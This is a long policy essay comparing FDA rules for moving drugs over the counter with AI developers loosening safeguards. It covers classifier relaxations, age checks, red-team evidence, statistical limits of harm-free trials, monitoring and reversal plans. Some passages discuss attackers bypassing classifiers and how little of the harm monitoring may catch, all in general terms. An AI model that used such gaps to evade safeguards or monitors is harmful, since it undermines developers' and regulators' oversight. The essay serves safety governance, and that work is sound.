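Joyce Ho suggested that a trial of the software's diagnoses might be enough, which assumes that patients will give the software the information required for a diagnosis. A team led from the University of Oxford tested that assumption in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025).

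The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

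| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either question. Many left out important details when they described the problem. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition, but people didn't always recognise it among the other suggestions or include it in their answer.

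A rough calculation shows how a good model can produce such a poor result. Suppose that people give enough detail 60 percent of the time, that the model is then right 95 percent of the time, and that people pick out its correct suggestion 60 percent of the time. The chance that all three happen is

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 34%

Only the 95 percent comes from the study. If the other two figures were right, a perfect model would raise the total to just 36 percent. Better medical knowledge would therefore barely help, but a chatbot that asked good follow-up questions and stated its conclusion clearly could raise the total a lot.

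The three models are old now, and newer ones may well be better at getting patients to supply missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario instead of describing their own pain. Testing the model alone would still not be enough, because only a test with people could show whether newer models have closed the gap. The researchers also tried simulated patients, with a language model playing the user, but these did not predict how real people would fail. That matters for the FDA, which considers virtual patients in its discussion paper as one way to test interactive devices. Simulations are an inexpensive and safe way to find obvious faults, but passing them is weak evidence that the public can use the product.

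Drug regulators learned something similar from omeprazole, whose users did worse at home than their comprehension scores suggested. The lesson also applies to Anthropic's decision in August to stop blocking questions about symptoms and lab results. A model's high scores on medical questions would be a good reason to expect a benefit, but the size of the benefit depends on what people ask and what they do with the answers.

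### What company frameworks ask before a safeguard is loosened

The FDA's switch rules apply when a company wants to loosen control of a drug already in use, while rules for frontier AI mostly apply when a developer releases a new model. A developer can therefore meet every launch condition and then weaken a safeguard weeks later, so we should ask what each set of rules would require then.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in any of these areas, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If OpenAI later loosens a classifier, the safeguards presumably still have to meet that standard, but OpenAI decides whether they do.

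The framework sets stricter conditions for loosening requirements in response to a competitor. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

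This is the closest OpenAI's policy comes to a switch application, since it names conditions that OpenAI has to meet beforehand. The last condition is the weakest, because if the competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still have stronger safeguards than the competitor. The condition about overall risk should prevent that, but outsiders would have to trust OpenAI's assessment, as METR had to trust OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss.

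Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. It said it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, went further. Anthropic no longer commits to adopting many of the strictest safeguards if its rivals don't, and relies more on publishing regular Risk Reports.

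Both clauses can reasonably be defended, because a developer that keeps blocking a dangerous ability that is freely available elsewhere mainly inconveniences its own users. But each company may cite the other to justify loosening its restrictions, so standards could fall step by step, as they could under DeepSeek's tiers.

Regular reports don't solve the timing problem either, since the August 2026 report did not cover the newly narrowed biology block. Such a report can show afterward that relaxing a restriction was a mistake, whereas the FDA requires the evidence before a drug can be sold over the counter.

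### What the laws and codes ask

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Retraining a model to refuse less might count as a substantial modification, but changing a separate classifier probably would not, because the model stays the same. On that reading, Anthropic could have narrowed its biology block without having to publish a new report.

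Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the justification may come after the change. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. This reporting is a form of post-switch surveillance, but it depends on the developer noticing the incident.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to what the FDA asks for. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable, how much safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. They must update the report when its justification has been "materially undermined".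 If a deliberate change to the model undermines it, they must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market.

If a developer relied on a wide biology block to justify releasing a model, narrowing the block would arguably undermine that justification, and the developer would have to give the AI Office a new one before making the change. The developer could dispute this by claiming that the narrower block is just as good or that a classifier is not part of the model. The code also requires the developer to list the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. That list could be the start of a reversal plan, but the code does not require the developer to restore a particular safeguard when one of those conditions occurs.

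All of these instruments mainly address catastrophic or systemic harm. They probably would not have covered ChatGPT's adult mode, even if its age check had treated millions of children as adults. By contrast, the FDA examines in great detail the everyday mistakes that ordinary buyers make.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that AI systems should go through a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. The drug cases support part of his argument. The FDA's reviewers could correct HRA Pharma's generous self-selection score for Opill because the law gave them access to the data, but nobody outside Anthropic could check its biology classifier in the same way.

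A reviewer can also require a company to answer difficult questions before approval. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the FDA's panel that the agency too often approves first and looks for problems afterwards. He wanted it to examine how an AI therapist's behaviour might change over time before allowing it on sale. Torous similarly said regulators should assume the worst about chatbots and require evidence to the contrary for each one.

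Critics doubt that approval would suit AI even if a good agency ran it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug is a fixed product with a known dose, while it is hard to define what a regulator would be approving in a frontier model. Several companies may be involved in building and deploying the model, and nobody can list its possible harms in advance. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and they expect better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation to help. The difficulty is smaller when a single restriction is relaxed, because whether a classifier may stop blocking questions about lab results is a much narrower question than whether a model is safe.

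The more familiar complaint is that reviews take too long. At the FDA's hearing, the head of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by analysing people's voices, said long reviews were hard on start-ups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly judged framework could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but it also said a framework could be too lax as well as too strict. The years Plan B spent under restriction show that delay can do harm too. An AI regulator that took as long would still be reviewing a model well after its developer had replaced it.

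Large developers might be able to afford such a process when small ones could not. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies while doing little to stop people who ignored it. Abrams wanted stricter reviews, but worried that companies would use an FDA authorisation as a defence when someone harmed by an autonomous therapist tried to hold them responsible.

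The concern about political misuse is harder to dismiss as special pleading, because such misuse happened at the FDA with Plan B. Officials could be at least as tempted to misuse power over AI models, since a model can write about politics as well as medicine. The June order against Fable 5 came with no published standard for lifting it, and within weeks the administration was approving individual customers for other models. This shows how much discretion officials have when no rule specifies what evidence would be enough, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

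Supporters could answer that political interference will happen with or without an approval process, and that a process at least leaves a record. GAO could reconstruct the Plan B decision because reviewers had written down their disagreement, and a judge could later overturn the restrictions. A private phone call between a minister and a chief executive would leave much less to examine. This seems right, but it supports published reasons and a right of appeal more than it supports approving every model.

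The FDA's predetermined change control plans for software might reduce the delay. In such a plan, a company describes future updates and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan in advance, the company can make those updates without a new application each time. Jacobson proposed a similar division of labour for AI therapists, in which developers test continuously and the FDA audits their testing. A plan of this kind could also cover loosening a classifier, provided that it set the pass marks before the developer saw the results.

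## The evidence and the reversal plan each kind of relaxation needs

A change control plan for loosening a classifier would need to specify pass marks, monitoring and which results would bring the restriction back. None of these has an agreed standard, but the drug and AI cases offer some guidance.

| Case | Who decided | Evidence on users | Evidence on harm | Monitoring | Time to reversal | Reversible? |
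|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovastatin, US | FDA, which refused | Most would-be buyers were unsuitable | Long prescription record | Never sold over the counter | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Plan B, US | FDA, a health secretary and a court | 585-person trial with few young teenagers | Safety data on over 15,000 women | Surveys of use | Not reversed | Yes |
| Opill, US | FDA | Trial with unreliable diaries | Long clinical experience | No new trial required | Not reversed | Yes |
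| Naloxone, US | FDA | Label study and simulated emergency | Safety reports, 2016 to 2021 | Pharmacy stock and prices | Not reversed | Yes |
| Domperidone, UK | MHRA | Pharmacists supervised sales | Tablets seemed well tolerated | Epidemiological studies | About 3 years after the manufacturers' warning | Yes |
| Codeine linctus, UK | MHRA | Pharmacists' accounts of persistent buyers | Few reports, unclear death records | Adverse event reports, poison centre calls, deaths | About 5 years after press reports began | Yes |
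| ChatGPT adult mode | OpenAI | Age check that reportedly misjudged 12% of minors | Ratings of chatbot responses | Never launched | Shelved before launch | Not applicable |
| Fable 5 launch | Anthropic, then the US government | Share of sessions blocked | A bypass that researchers reported | Stored requests, outside reports | 3 days after launch | Access yes, answers no |
| Fable 5 biology change | Anthropic | 85% fewer fallbacks | No published miss rate | Stored requests | Not reversed | Access yes, answers no |
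| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Identity checks | Tests of what the model would do | Users' activity | Days to weeks for some accounts | Access yes, answers no |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Readers' credibility ratings | Partners' studies, no strong evidence of misuse | Public signs of misuse | Not applicable | No |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Assumed a skilled attacker | Malicious fine-tuning | No view of downloaded copies | Not applicable | No |

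Drug regulators usually knew a lot about the drug and less about the people who would use it. AI developers have published most about how their models respond to test requests and less about who gets past the safeguards or what happens to people afterwards.

None of the reversals was both quick and based on a good record of harm. Waiting for proof of harm is slow, so a developer needs to decide in advance which warnings are serious enough to act on.

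### Where the comparison with medicines is weakest

People who misuse a statin or a contraceptive pill mostly put themselves at risk, while someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers harms people who never agreed to the risk. So the FDA's reasoning about Opill, which compared the pill with what each woman would otherwise use, applies much better to health questions and adult erotica than to hacking. People also misread drug labels in much the same way from year to year, whereas attackers study a classifier and change their requests to get past it.

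This objection applies least to codeine linctus, because the people who misused it did so deliberately and adapted to controls. Misuse was also spread across several codeine products. The MHRA counted only three reports of addiction to the linctus itself, but The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA consults on reclassifying codeine linctus as a prescription-only medicine* (2023) gives 116 reports since 2018 of recreational abuse, dependence or withdrawal for codeine medicines as a group. An AI developer that monitors only its own model may likewise see a small part of a larger problem.

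Codeine poisonings fell by about half after Australia restricted the drug, although, according to *Impact of Up-Scheduling Medicines on Pharmacy Personnel, Using Codeine as an Example*, some pharmacists thought that misusers had merely switched from "pharmacist-shopping" to "doctor-shopping". A restriction that some people get around can still prevent a lot of harm, so the fact that some users can bypass a classifier is a poor reason to abandon it.

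Even codeine is an imperfect comparison for AI models. A buyer who finds a careless pharmacist gets a bottle or two, while someone who finds a way past a classifier can post the method online for anyone to use. People who misuse codeine also mainly hurt themselves. Pseudoephedrine is closer in that respect, because a few buyers can use it to make methamphetamine for many other people. New Zealand's experience with pseudoephedrine suggests checking how much of the harm depends on the restricted source.

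A second objection is that a switch follows years of experience with one molecule, while Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in less than three months. Cangadis‐Douglass and colleagues note that codeine-related deaths in Australia rose from 3.5 to 8.7 per million people between 2000 and 2009. Researchers could track that rise because the drug stayed the same. Carpenter and Ezell point out that pooling data requires comparable products, and that even a small modification can change an AI system's risks.

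This objection is fairly weak against the statin questionnaire and the Opill self-selection study, because they tested how well people were screened for a product rather than the product itself. Similarly, a good study of an age check should still be useful when the developer changes the model behind it. Developers also collect data much faster than drug companies, since a popular model can handle thousands of conversations in minutes. So the objection is serious for harms that are rare or slow to appear, but much less so for frequent, immediate ones.

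AI developers also mostly judge their own evidence, whereas the FDA could check and correct HRA Pharma's scoring. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well in front of the FDA, because their profits depend on its future decisions.

Plan B is still relevant despite this objection, because it shows that an outside agency can also judge badly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the White House's handling of Fable 5 was in some ways worse. It argues that the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas the government restricted Fable 5 without a public standard. Developers could adopt much of the FDA's procedure without an approval agency, for instance by giving an independent auditor their pass marks before a study starts and the raw data when it ends.

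### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose, with invented numbers, that loosening a classifier would newly allow a million requests a day. The developer first allows 1 percent of them for 30 days and sees no harmful event in

10,000 × 30 = 300,000

uses. If the true rate of harmful events is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. The 95 percent upper limit is therefore about 3/n, the formula used earlier for a classifier's miss rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when they hear of a series of operations without complications. Here the limit is 1 in 100,000.

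That is less reassuring once the developer multiplies it by the full number of requests, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends. Full release brings 30 million newly allowed requests in 30 days, so a rate at the limit would mean 300 harmful events. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the developer should expect three harmful events in the first month of full release but only 0.03 in the trial, which would have a 97 percent chance of finding none. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10 million at the trial's pace would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

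The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every harmful event. If it notices only a share d of them, the limit rises to

3 / (n × d)

| Share of harmful events noticed | Highest rate consistent with a clean trial | Events in a month of full release at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 600 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 |

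A developer can estimate part of d by planting known harmful requests among those its reviewers read. But reviewers who catch every planted request may still not learn that somebody used an innocent-looking answer in an attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides monitoring data into how developers integrate and use a model, how people use applications built on it, and what incidents and effects follow. Request logs cover only usage, so a developer that relies on them alone could have a very low d for the harms that matter most.

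Requests from the same person are not independent either. If 10,000 people made the 300,000 requests, and the danger comes from a few malicious people rather than from occasional bad answers, the sample size is 10,000 and the limit is 3 in 10,000 people. Attackers may also stay away until the full release.

A developer will look at the results every day and may stop testing when they look good, but an ordinary confidence limit is valid only if the sample size was fixed in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a limit that stays valid under repeated checking, for the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen before. That chance matters because people can count only the harms they know to look for.

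### Evidence for harms too rare to count

A trial of 300,000 uses has a 97 percent chance of showing no harm if the harm rate is 1 in 10 million, and a 100 percent chance if the rate is zero. A harm-free trial therefore does little to show which rate is true. Kaur (2026) argues more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that ordinary test prompts can give good evidence about common harms, but that no practical number of them is enough for sufficiently rare ones.

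Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence per test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (people who try to break a system in order to test it) would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm to provide that much evidence, if one in 1,000 produced harm from the unsafe model and one in 2,000 from the safe one. But if the team would break both models 90 percent of the time, its failure would be no evidence of safety. A developer could check whether the team's failure is informative by also giving the team a safeguard that the developer knows is weak.

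Forecasting can somewhat extend the results of a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured each request's chance of producing a harmful output, even when that chance was too small to show up in one attempt. The highest chances rose fairly predictably as the number of requests grew. The researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, so it suits accidents and unsophisticated misuse better than attackers who adapt.

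For catastrophes, a developer needs to ask how much its model would help someone who is trying to cause one. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a way to estimate this. Red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long the safeguards delay them. Experts then estimate how many novices would attempt a large-scale attack, how long they would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. In simplified form,

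added harm = attempts × damage per success × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously attempt an attack. One in 1,000 would succeed without the model, one in 200 with an unrestricted model and one in 800 with a safeguarded one. The unrestricted model would then add one successful attack every five years, and the safeguarded one would add one every 80 years. A month-long trial of ordinary users could not detect that difference.

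Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs are highly uncertain. The estimate is still useful because critics can dispute each number separately, which they cannot do when a developer says only that its safeguards are strong. A developer considering a relaxation should run the estimate for both the old safeguard and the new one, because the decision depends on the difference between the two results.

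### Corrections short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous. It borrows from how companies respond to computer break-ins and sorts the options into five kinds. The last column here gives their likely weaknesses for undoing a relaxation.

| Correction | Examples | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
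| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or keep only approved ones | Attackers open new accounts or steal approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Cap requests per hour | One answer may be enough to do harm |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the model's working memory | Harmless work suffers too |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing | Users can misstate their purpose |
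| Shut down | Withdraw the model from everyone | Businesses and hospitals may depend on it |

In one of their hypothetical cases, a company relaxes a restriction by raising its cap on requests per hour. This makes autonomous agents practical, and political groups use them to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the cap for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. The US government's order against Fable 5 was much less targeted, since everyone lost the model for every purpose.

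O'Brien and colleagues want developers to choose triggers in advance and decide who may act on them. Some corrections should be automatic, because a person cannot read a dangerous answer in time to stop it. In another of their cases, the security team discovers a serious problem while the chief executive is asleep, and the team's head has the authority to shut the model down. They also want customers to have a fallback ready, and they set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

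A decision is easier to reverse early. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw a model once customers rely on it. A developer should therefore schedule its first formal review within days of a relaxation.

Published plans are often vague about triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for promising to pause development "when necessary" without saying when that would be. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the developer Cohere has an incident response plan but gives no operational details. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, want companies to publish their criteria for extending access, withdrawing it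 and never granting it.

A promise to gather evidence later also needs a penalty for breaking it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31 percent of their commitments to run further studies. AI developers will probably keep fewer of their voluntary promises, because no AI auditor has the FDA's legal powers. One remedy is to give each relaxation an expiry date, after which the old restriction returns unless the developer has published the promised results.

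The requirements that follow are inferences from these cases and methods. No law or agency imposes them, and their numbers are starting points for discussion.

### Everyday content

Answering questions about lab results or high-school biology seldom gives anyone a dangerous new ability, and a developer can restore a block within hours. Suppose a bad change does as much harm each day as a good one does good, the model stays in use for a year, and the developer would spot a problem within a week. Under the formula used earlier for hosted models, the developer then needs to be only about 2 percent sure that the change is good. In practice it should be surer than that, because checking takes little effort.

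**User study.** The developer writes test requests with agreed right answers and sets a pass mark before running them. If people will act on the answers, as with medical symptoms, it also gives the new behaviour to a random group of users and compares their decisions with those of other users. This comparison can run during the release, since people already look up symptoms elsewhere.

In the misuse test, experts read 3,000 past requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one would allow. At five minutes each, this takes 250 hours, or about three weeks for two people. The developer scores both classifiers against both the old and the new rules, and reports how many harmless requests each classifier blocked and how many harmful ones it missed.

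**Staging.** One percent of traffic for a week is probably enough. In the invented example, that is 70,000 uses. Finding no harm in them would rule out harms more frequent than about 1 in 23,000 uses, if reviewers miss nothing.

**Reversal plan.** Reviewers keep reading a random sample of requests. If more than a set share are harmful, whoever is on duty restores the old threshold without asking senior managers.

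Requiring more evidence would mostly hurt ordinary users. In the example, the restriction would block 30 million requests, nearly all harmless, during each extra month of study.

### Age-gated content

The comparison with Opill fits adults who want erotica fairly well, because they mainly risk harm to themselves, but it doesn't fit children who get past the age check. The developer therefore needs separate evidence for each group.

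Researchers could test the age check by putting a harmless page behind it and paying teenagers, with their parents' consent, to try to reach the page. Suppose the check must admit fewer than 1 percent of minors to pass. If 10 of 2,000 teenagers get through, the upper end of the confidence interval is about 0.9 percent and the check passes. If 15 get through, the upper end is about 1.2 percent and the check fails. By the earlier estimate for ChatGPT, even 1 percent would be about a million children, which is a good reason to require proof of age for erotica instead of relying on predictions of age. The developer should also report how many adults the check turns away.

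For adults, the main user study is the randomised trial described earlier for ChatGPT, lasting several months and measuring attachment and wellbeing. Restrictions on short stories could be relaxed first, and those on persistent romantic role play could stay in place until the trial's results are available.

The reversal plan needs two triggers because the feature can fail in two ways. If a monthly retest shows that too many minors are getting access, the developer suspends the feature for everyone who has not shown proof of age. If the trial finds more than a set increase in serious attachment among adults, the developer withdraws the role play and keeps the stories. It should do this gradually, because a sudden withdrawal may hurt the most attached users most. The MHRA had good reason to restrict codeine linctus immediately once it had decided to, because people might otherwise have stocked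 up, but users can't stock up on conversations with a hosted chatbot.

These requirements would delay the feature by perhaps a year and exclude adults who refuse to show identification. Some would turn to services with weaker safeguards. If the trial found that many people were already using such services and doing badly, that would be a reason to launch sooner.

### Dual-use expertise

Help with virology or writing exploits can be very valuable to professionals but very dangerous if misused. Records from vetted users can serve as the user study, but they provide little evidence of what malicious, unvetted users would do.

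The misuse test therefore has to measure both uplift and the strength of the safeguards. For uplift, one group attempts a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with the model, and another attempts it with a fixed baseline of the best tools available a year earlier. Separately, a well-paid red team tries to get past the proposed safeguards, and the developer records how many hours that takes.

Long tasks need particular care. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four steps where an AI agent has failed ten times at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, that record supports the claim that the risk is at most 1 percent over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. Somebody breaking into a network can often save their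 progress, so developers should assume in testing that the agent can too. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

Restrictions can be relaxed in stages by task as well as by user. Anthropic allowed the public to look for flaws in source code while still blocking exploits, which seems a sensible order. Defenders can also get access first, with a fixed period to repair the flaws they find.

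How fast the reversal must be depends on how quickly an attack can follow a bypass. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can correct a problem within a month. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to exceed the limit after someone found a universal bypass, because the simulated novices needed a long time to carry out an attack. The numbers were only examples, and they warn that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, which may be the case for an exploit. For cybersecurity, a bypass above an agreed severity should automatically restore the old classifier for the public while approved defenders keep access, and an outside reviewer should agree before the developer loosens it again. A new model needs a fresh uplift test even if the classifier stays the same.

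Excessive caution would harm professionals. Each month that defenders go without a capable model leaves flaws unrepaired, and attackers may get similar tools elsewhere. If the uplift test shows that the model adds almost nothing to what last year's tools could do, the developer should not need to demonstrate that its safeguards are nearly unbreakable.

### Open weights

O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because developers cannot enforce corrections once people have the weights. Any evidence that could stop an open model's release therefore has to be gathered beforehand.

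A period of hosted access with logging can serve as the user study, provided it lasts months rather than days. The developer should also find out who needs the weights. Some users only want to retrain the model, and Kembery and colleagues suggest that a hosted retraining service might serve them while remaining reversible. Others, such as hospitals that cannot send patient records to another company, need their own copy.

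For the misuse test, outside experts should receive the model's weights and a realistic attacker's budget, then try to make the model as dangerous as they can. They should do the same with the strongest existing open models, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss. Before testing begins, the developer should publish the thresholds for passing, including one for the model's absolute level of danger.

Publishing smaller versions of a model first provides some evidence, though less about abilities that appear only in the largest version. Before the full release, the developer can share dangerous findings with the people who would have to defend against them, and wait for fixes.

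After publishing a model, the developer can still prepare for harm. It can fund a team to investigate suspected misuse, warn likely victims and ask hosting sites to remove versions built for attacks. It can also commit to stopping its next release if a specified finding emerges. These steps limit the damage but do not reverse publication, so a developer that would be comfortable releasing a model only if it could recall it should keep the model hosted.

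The harm from refusing is also hard to see, because researchers who never got the weights cannot report what they would have discovered. Kembery and colleagues warn that overly restrictive access could concentrate power and delay safety research. For a small model much less capable than those people can already download, a full worst-case study would probably not be worth doing.

### When the requirements themselves do harm

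Opponents of pre-approval think even modest demands tend to grow. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy, and that large companies can survive delays that would ruin start-ups. The first argument applies less to a single relaxation, since the rest of the model stays available during the delay. The second is more troubling, because a company with 10,000 users cannot put 16,000 people in each half of a trial.

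Small developers could share studies of age checks or emotional attachment, much as any company could use the naloxone label that the FDA paid for. They would still have to test their own classifiers, but most companies can review a few thousand requests.

Triggers can also be too sensitive. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf", and O'Brien and colleagues expect staff to start ignoring alarms if most are false. A developer that had to withdraw a feature over every trivial bypass would have a good reason to stop looking for bypasses.
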